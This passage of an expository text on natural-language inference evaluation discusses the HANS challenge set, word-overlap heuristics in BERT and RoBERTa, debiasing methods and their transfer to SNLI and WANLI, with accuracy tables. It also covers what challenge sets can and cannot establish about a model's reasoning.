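2. It looks up the resulting pattern in a table of HANS templates and gives the label it finds there.
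3. If it finds no match, it answers "entailment".

For "The managers near the scientist resigned" and "The scientist resigned", the pattern is "the noun-1 preposition the noun-2 verb" followed by "the noun-2 verb". The table lists this pattern as non-entailment, which is correct. The program should score close to 100% on HANS for both labels. On MultiNLI it would get about a third of the pairs right, because it would almost always answer "entailment". It would also fail on HANS-like sentences that use a preposition not on its list.

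The person who wrote the program's table worked out the facts in it about who did what, and the program cannot extend them to a new construction. So the table can reflect real facts without the program dealing with meaning, even in its tiny language. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that hand-coded rules might do well on HANS.

How much the thought experiment matters for a real model depends on how that model was trained. BERT would not learn the thirty templates from MultiNLI, so a gain after ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to come from such a table. The table is a serious alternative explanation for a gain if the model was trained on HANS-like pairs, or if it is a language model whose developers may have included HANS in its training data.

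A model that avoids one shortcut can still use another. Schwartz and Stanovsky give an example with four training sentences, where "very good" and "not bad" are labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" are labeled negative. Each of the four words is equally common with both labels, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize the four sentences. It will then probably label "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good", and will have to guess on "good" alone.

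A model can also have no obvious shortcut and hardly any inference ability. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) tested pretrained BERT before any NLI training. They joined premise and hypothesis with a gap and compared how likely "yes", "maybe" and "no" were to fill it. BERT got 57.5% of the entailed HANS pairs and 53.1% of the non-entailed ones right, so it did not favour entailment much, but it was barely better than chance on HANS and scored only 42% on MultiNLI. After fine-tuning in their 32-example setting, it got 98.3% of the entailed HANS pairs and 3.3% of the non-entailed ones right, so it had acquired a bias towards entailment from very few examples.

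Grammatical information might become more accessible if debiasing taught models to use more of a sentence's meaning. Mendelson and Belinkov probed their models for nine properties of sentences, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. For that property, average compression was 1.96 in the debiased models, 1.83 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.11 in pretrained BERT. Most of the differences between debiased and ordinary models were about this small. Debiased models may still make better use of grammatical information they already had, as the missed connection hypothesis would predict.

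### What happens at other degrees of overlap

HANS contains only pairs with complete overlap, so it cannot test how a model handles pairs with less overlap, which are much more common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls this a question of content validity, which is whether a test covers all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure.

Rajaee and colleagues tested the rest of the range of word overlap. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, three runs each, and tested them on all of SNLI, sorted by the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. They merged neutral and contradiction into one label, as HANS does. The table gives accuracy in per cent. It also gives d′, which measures how well a model separates the two labels. The d′ values are calculated from BERT's accuracies.

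| Word overlap | BERT: entailed | BERT: non-entailed | BERT: d′ | RoBERTa: entailed | RoBERTa: non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7 | 13.3 | 1.6 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 2.4 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 2.1 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 2.0 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 | 2.0 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
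| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 2.0 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 2.0 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The strong bias towards entailment exists only at complete overlap. When one or two words differ, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rises from 13% to 83%. At low overlap the bias reverses, and BERT rejects nearly half of the hypotheses that do follow. In one such pair, the premise is "Several young people sit at a table playing poker" and the hypothesis describes "youthful human beings" around "a flat surface" with a card game.

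The 13.3% is probably too low. The shares that Gururangan and colleagues found imply that about 16,700 of SNLI's entailed hypotheses overlap completely with their premise, compared with about 760 of the non-entailed ones. If annotators had mislabeled 2% of these entailed pairs as non-entailed, those roughly 330 pairs would make up over 40% of the non-entailed group, and BERT would be marked wrong for classifying them correctly. Rajaee and colleagues mention that SNLI's labels are noisy, especially in minority groups like this one. HANS does not have this problem, and Rajaee and colleagues' BERT got 29.3% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS right.

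Joshi and colleagues found a similar contrast for BERT, which got 12.9% of the non-entailed pairs right in HANS but 82.5% of those with more than 80% overlap in MultiNLI. They attribute the difference to constructions in HANS that are rare in MultiNLI. The SNLI figures suggest that complete overlap also matters by itself, since photo captions seldom have such constructions. Wrong labels make it hard to say how much it matters.

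The reverse bias may be partly a sensible default. Low overlap goes with non-entailment in SNLI and MultiNLI, so "non-entailment" is the better guess there when a model's prediction is otherwise uncertain. The d′ values fit this explanation, because they are nearly the same at every overlap level below 80% and mostly the threshold changes. They are only a rough guide, though, because the pairs also differ between levels, and many non-entailed hypotheses at low overlap are easy to reject because they are about something else.

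Missing knowledge may contribute too. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on MultiNLI pairs with high overlap, balancing the labels so that overlap did not predict them. The model still did badly on entailed pairs with low overlap. They suggest that such pairs require world knowledge, for example that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. HANS does not test this kind of inference.

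#### Debiasing and the reverse bias

Rajaee and colleagues also tested three ways of making models more robust. The first was to fine-tune for 20 passes over the data instead of three. The second was to give the main model extra training on "forgettable" examples, which are pairs that a very simple model never learned or learned and then forgot. The third was PoE with TinyBERT.

All three debiasing methods raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs with complete overlap, PoE the most, but lowered it somewhat on entailed pairs with complete overlap. At low overlap, the debiased models did about as badly as the ordinary models on entailed pairs. Concluding from their HANS scores that overlap no longer biases their predictions would therefore be wrong for a large part of SNLI.

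The same study also has evidence for the opposite view. WANLI is a separate NLI dataset of examples written by GPT-3 and checked by crowd workers, and it seems to have fewer artifacts than MultiNLI. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent, again with a calculated d′.

| Training | MultiNLI | HANS | HANS entailed | HANS non-entailed | HANS d′ | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 63.9 | 98.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 56.9 |
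| Longer fine-tuning | 83.4 | 65.8 | 99.0 | 32.6 | 1.9 | 58.0 |
| Forgettable examples | 82.7 | 73.8 | 91.8 | 55.9 | 1.5 | 59.0 |
| PoE | 80.0 | 66.9 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 0.9 | 71.6 |

PoE raised accuracy on WANLI by almost 15 points, and RoBERTa gained about as much, from 59.7% to 73.4%. These gains are much larger than the variation between runs and the gains of about a point that debiased models have shown on most other transfer datasets. The paper gives only overall accuracy on WANLI, so some of the gain may come from answering "entailment" less often.

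The WANLI results also give little support to the idea that HANS scores predict performance on other datasets. The forgettable-examples method had the highest HANS score but almost no improvement on WANLI. PoE had by far the best WANLI result, despite a modest HANS score, and seems to have made BERT worse at separating the two labels in HANS.

Tests for other biases also give conflicting results. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one such test often do poorly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the test that most resembles the problem at hand.

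### What these tests can still establish

Most of these objections are to conclusions drawn from a model's success, and the people who build such tests have usually claimed less. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), which tests models on slightly edited examples, says that its tests have only "negative predictive power". They can reveal that a model's boundary between labels is wrong, but they can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every possible edit. The paper points out that challenge sets and ordinary test sets have the same limit.

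McCoy and colleagues were similarly careful about their first results, which they called "consistent with" the three heuristics. But they also recommended HANS for measuring progress, and a test that is good at exposing heuristics can be mediocre at that. BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects was enough to show that a model with 84% on MultiNLI could ignore who did what to whom, but no single score could show that a later model never does.

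A low HANS score also needs checking before it counts as evidence of a heuristic. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) takes poor performance on HANS as a sign that a model is "likely using these heuristics". That conclusion is fair when people find the pairs manageable and nearly all the model's errors are on non-entailed pairs, as BERT's were. It would be wrong for a model that labels every pair as non-entailed, or for one that scores near 50% because HANS looks nothing like its training data.

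Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing a conclusion until the evidence supports its assumptions. For example, after training on the swapped MultiNLI sentences, BERT also did much better on prepositional phrases, which those sentences weren't designed to teach. This supports the claim that BERT can learn from one construction to attend to word order in another. It doesn't support extending that claim to passives, most of which the same model still got wrong.
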